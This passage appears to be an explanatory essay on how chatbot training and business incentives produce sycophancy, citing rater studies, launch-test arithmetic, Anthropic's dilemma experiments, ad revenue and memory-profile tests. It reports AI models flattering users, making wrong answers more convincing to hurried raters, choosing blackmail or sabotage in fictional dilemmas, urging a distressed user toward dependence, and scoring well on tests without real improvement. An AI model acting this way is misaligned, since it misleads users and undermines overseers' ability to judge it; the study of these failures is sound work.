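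Before the language model was trained, raters on the reading task did little better than guessing, which would have been wrong half the time because each question had two possible answers. After it was trained on the first reward model, they were wrong more than half the time. Three minutes may be too short for a passage of that length, although people who rate chatbots often spend no longer.

Williams and colleagues, whose study appeared soon afterwards, treat this as evidence from real people that supports their findings with simulated ones. OpenAI's April 2025 update gave an example from a live product. The results of Wen and colleagues are less informative about how often current chatbots do this. Their models had only 7 billion parameters and may have had few ways to win approval by getting more answers right. A stronger model can do that more often, but it can also argue better for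 a wrong answer.

### Judging later or with more information

Panels of three to five people with no time limit set the correct answers in the reading task. Hurried raters disagreed with the panels more after training than before. One of the two reward models had also learned from people who judged without a time limit, yet training with it made wrong answers more convincing by about as much as training with the one based on Arena votes. The original judgments may have been sound and the reward model a poor copy of them, in which case developers won't fix the problem just by giving raters more time.

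Delaying the rating helps most when events reveal the truth. A traveller whose booking never existed will find out at the airport, and a programmer will notice when the code crashes. A rating collected after that would count against the lies in the booking experiment. A delay would do less to discourage flattering advice. Someone who is told they were right about a quarrel, and never apologises, may think just as well of the advice a month later because they still haven't heard the other person's side. They need that information to judge the advice better, and waiting may not provide it.

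Developers can also change what they ask users. In the same session, Hall and Hart's participants rated the validating chatbot as more enjoyable but reported learning more from the challenging one. A company that asked only about enjoyment would train its model to validate users. Asking what they had learned might train it to challenge them instead, and the company wouldn't have to wait longer for the answers.

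## Limits on drift in chatbot training

Developers train chatbots on more than approval, and a launch test is a crude way to shape a model. Chatbots might therefore drift less than the experiments on approval suggest, or in a different direction from feeds and games.

### How strongly launch tests select

Launch tests put only weak selection pressure on a model, because each decision to launch or not carries at most one bit of information. A company that makes 50 such decisions a year gets at most 50 bits to shape a model with billions of parameters.

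Training on comparisons supplies much more information than A/B testing. Even if only 55% of raters' choices match what most people would prefer, a million comparisons carry about 7,200 bits. Testing more variants doesn't close the gap, since picking the best of 100 supplies fewer than 7 bits.

Counting bits can give false comfort, though, because a few are enough to move a single trait a long way if every test pushes it in the same direction. Suppose that candidate updates differ at random in how much they change flattery, with a standard deviation of 1 point on some scale, and that these changes have a correlation of 0.3 with the launch metric. On average, 50 launches then have these effects:

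| Launch rule | Bits per launch | Change in flattery after 50 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch everything | 0 | 0 |
| Launch the better half | 1 | +12 |
| Launch the best of 10 | 3.3 | +23 |
| Launch the best of 100 | 6.6 | +38 |

Chance alone would typically move flattery by about 7 points in either direction. A company that launches the better half of its updates might drift a lot or hardly at all, while one that picks from 100 variants each time would almost certainly drift. The correlation of 0.3 is invented and probably too high for a noisy one-week test.

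The table also assumes that updates are neutral on average before testing. If training used user signals, the typical candidate may already flatter users more than the current version does, and selection in the launch test adds to that. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update.

The shift toward positive sentiment in Meta's AI characters also suggests that training matters more than launch tests, since much of it came before the public launch. The one-bit argument is a good reason to expect little drift from launch tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a company that trains on user signals.

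### Answer keys, raters and written principles

When a chatbot is rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests, flattering the user doesn't raise the reward. The more a developer uses such tasks, the smaller the share of training that can reward flattery. But sycophancy probably does the most damage in conversations about quarrels, plans and beliefs, where there is rarely a correct answer to check against.

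Developers still need human judgment for those conversations, but people don't always prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no preference for validation in their five-country dataset. When they split the four-way choices into pairs, the preferred answer was more validating than the other in 15.8% of them and less validating in 14.3%. Under the formula for ideal training with β = 0.1, a preference that small would raise the share of validating answers from 10% to 23%, while the preference in Arena's votes would raise it to about 80%.

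Raters also responded differently to higher stakes. Arena voters favored validating answers by 8 points in low-stakes conversations and by 16 in high-stakes ones, while the lean among Anthropic's crowdworkers fell from 12.5 points to 3. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, so this doesn't show that better instructions would fix the problem. It does mean that developers can't assume training will always converge on one fixed "human preference."

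A developer can also train a chatbot on a written description of how it should behave. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes how Anthropic has done this with Claude. Researchers write descriptions of traits, and Claude generates questions that might bring out a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the description. Training then uses these rankings in place of human choices. Anthropic has since written a longer constitution, which explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec.

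OpenAI has also taken a firmer position on engagement since August 2025. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

As Lambert points out, outsiders don't know how much effort a developer puts into making a model follow the developer's document. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched HH, so having the principle was not enough to prevent it.

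The wording of a principle matters too. In the AI-judge experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a Claude model wrote the grading criteria from the researchers' instructions, which did not mention sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Of the 20 values, supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement the most, by 6 percentage points. The average effect grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3 by the end of training, when it was still growing.

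### Whether good behaviour carries over

No developer can write an example for every situation, so principles help only if the model applies them where it had no training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4, they compared several kinds of extra training:

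| Extra training | Harmful choices in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% or less |

The examples in the second row all showed the right choice, but the model learned little from them. Adding the reasons for each choice made a large difference. The advice in the last row least resembled the test, because the user had to make the decision and the model only discussed it. It still worked as well as the best of the others, with about 1/28 of the data.

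Training on the advice also improved results on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas close to the test had improved the test score without improving results elsewhere as much. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

The team also tried choosing the training examples with the reward model from Anthropic's human-feedback training, which models what people prefer. This worked worse than using plain examples of good conduct, so the reward model was a poor guide to how an AI should act in these situations.

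The good results may not extend to flattery, because the tests covered blackmail and sabotage. In another experiment, the team showed that improvements from training on documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmlessness. Training on thumbs-up ratings could instead work against those improvements, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting its rewards when training encourages it to. A more relevant experiment would first teach a model to avoid flattery, then reward it for users' approval.

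In a later and less encouraging assessment from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which depended on carefully written data. In those earlier experiments, when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, harmful choices rose to 19%, close to the rate with no extra training.

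A trained character can also weaken during a conversation. Lambert describes an experiment in which a model talked to a simulated user in emotional distress. The model's internal activity gradually moved away from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant, and by the sixteenth turn it was telling the user that it wanted to be their only connection. When the researchers limited how far the activity could move from that pattern, the model offered to listen but warned that isolation was unhealthy. A safety test made up of single questions would have missed the change.

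### What each source of revenue rewards

An ad-funded feed earns more when people watch more. A chatbot subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses. Subscriptions therefore give the company little reason to prolong conversations. But the company still benefits from whatever makes people renew, which can be usefulness, habit or attachment, as with the subscribers who wanted to keep GPT-4o.

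Business customers often buy chatbots for other people to use. An employer has little reason to buy flattery for its staff, and a software company will notice if the code doesn't work. But OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) also lists usage-priced access among the company's sources of income, and that pricing brings in more when answers are longer. Customers can limit the incentive to lengthen answers by comparing their bills with the results.

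These arguments are about incentives, and there is little evidence of how much those incentives affect training. Companies that make money in different ways also differ in their models, users and data. A useful comparison would tune one model separately for a subscription product and an ad-funded one, then measure how the two versions treat users.

Advertising is the closest link between chatbots and feeds. Altman called it a "last resort" in October 2024 and said that ads somewhat misalign the interests of users and the company, according to Tubefilter (2026). OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had used them, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

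Ad revenue is still modest for a product of that size. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a shopping peak that may not last. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026. At the $2 billion rate, ads earn about $1.70 a year for each weekly user, while a $20-a-month subscriber brings in $240. The $1.70 average understates what ads earn from people who see them, because it includes people who never do. For now, OpenAI still has more to gain from persuading a free user to subscribe than from showing that user a few more ads. This could change, since ads were bringing in only $1 billion a year in August.

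OpenAI lets advertisers pay for views or for clicks, and the two payment methods reward different chatbot behavior. In the ad format OpenAI announced in January, an ad appears below an answer, so payment per view rewards giving more answers, while payment per click rewards answers that lead people to consider buying something. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes click pricing as tying revenue to engagement, but this means engagement with the ad, since a user can chat for hours without clicking on one.

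OpenAI also said ads would not appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health, or in accounts it believes belong to minors. OpenAI would then earn nothing directly from ads in a long conversation about loneliness, although the user might come back later to shop. If the general forecast is right, ad revenue would push ChatGPT toward product recommendations more than companionship.

OpenAI's principles rule out letting ads influence ChatGPT's answers, which the company says are optimized for helpfulness. Indirect influence would be harder to exclude. If OpenAI counted ad revenue in the tests it uses to decide which version to launch, those tests could favour a version that steers conversations toward shopping, even if nobody had trained the model to do that. The principles don't specify which measures OpenAI uses for these decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether this could happen.

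### Sycophancy tests and the effect of memory

Tests run since April 2025 show that sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48%, with some Claude models close to zero. All of these models came from large developers, so commercial chatbot training doesn't always produce a high rate.

Models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34% of the time) than with those who seemed open to it (14%).

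These results don't establish whether sycophancy has fallen since 2025. The 14 models come from five companies and differ in size, so comparing them doesn't show a trend over time. The newest are from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. Measuring progress would require running the same test on successive versions of each product, using the settings ordinary users have.

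Memory is the setting most likely to make a test without user history misleading. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from each student's conversations, and counted how often the models failed to say that the person asking had done anything wrong.

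| Model | Change in agreement with a memory profile of the student |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | no significant change |

Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it had the conversations themselves instead of a profile. It also became 15% more agreeable after an artificial conversation unrelated to the student. Some of the effect may therefore come from having any earlier conversation in its context, rather than from information about the user.

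Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these explanations with a larger set of invented users. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The matching profile's effect shrank from 7 points to between 2 and 4 when about 32,000 tokens of conversation came between the profile and the question.

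Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 were each among the newest models in their studies. This is a hopeful sign, but two models are not enough to show that developers have solved the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction. That would make the chatbot less personal, and OpenAI sells expanded memory as part of its $8 subscription.

Better scores on sycophancy tests will also need careful reading, because developers can now achieve them fairly easily. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, and succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable. A benchmark is a proxy metric too, and Kutasov and colleagues' first attempts show how a model can improve on a test without improving much elsewhere.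 Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check because, Lindsey reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier versions without writing its reasoning down. The most useful sycophancy test would be one the developer had never trained on, with long conversations and the user's memory profile switched on.
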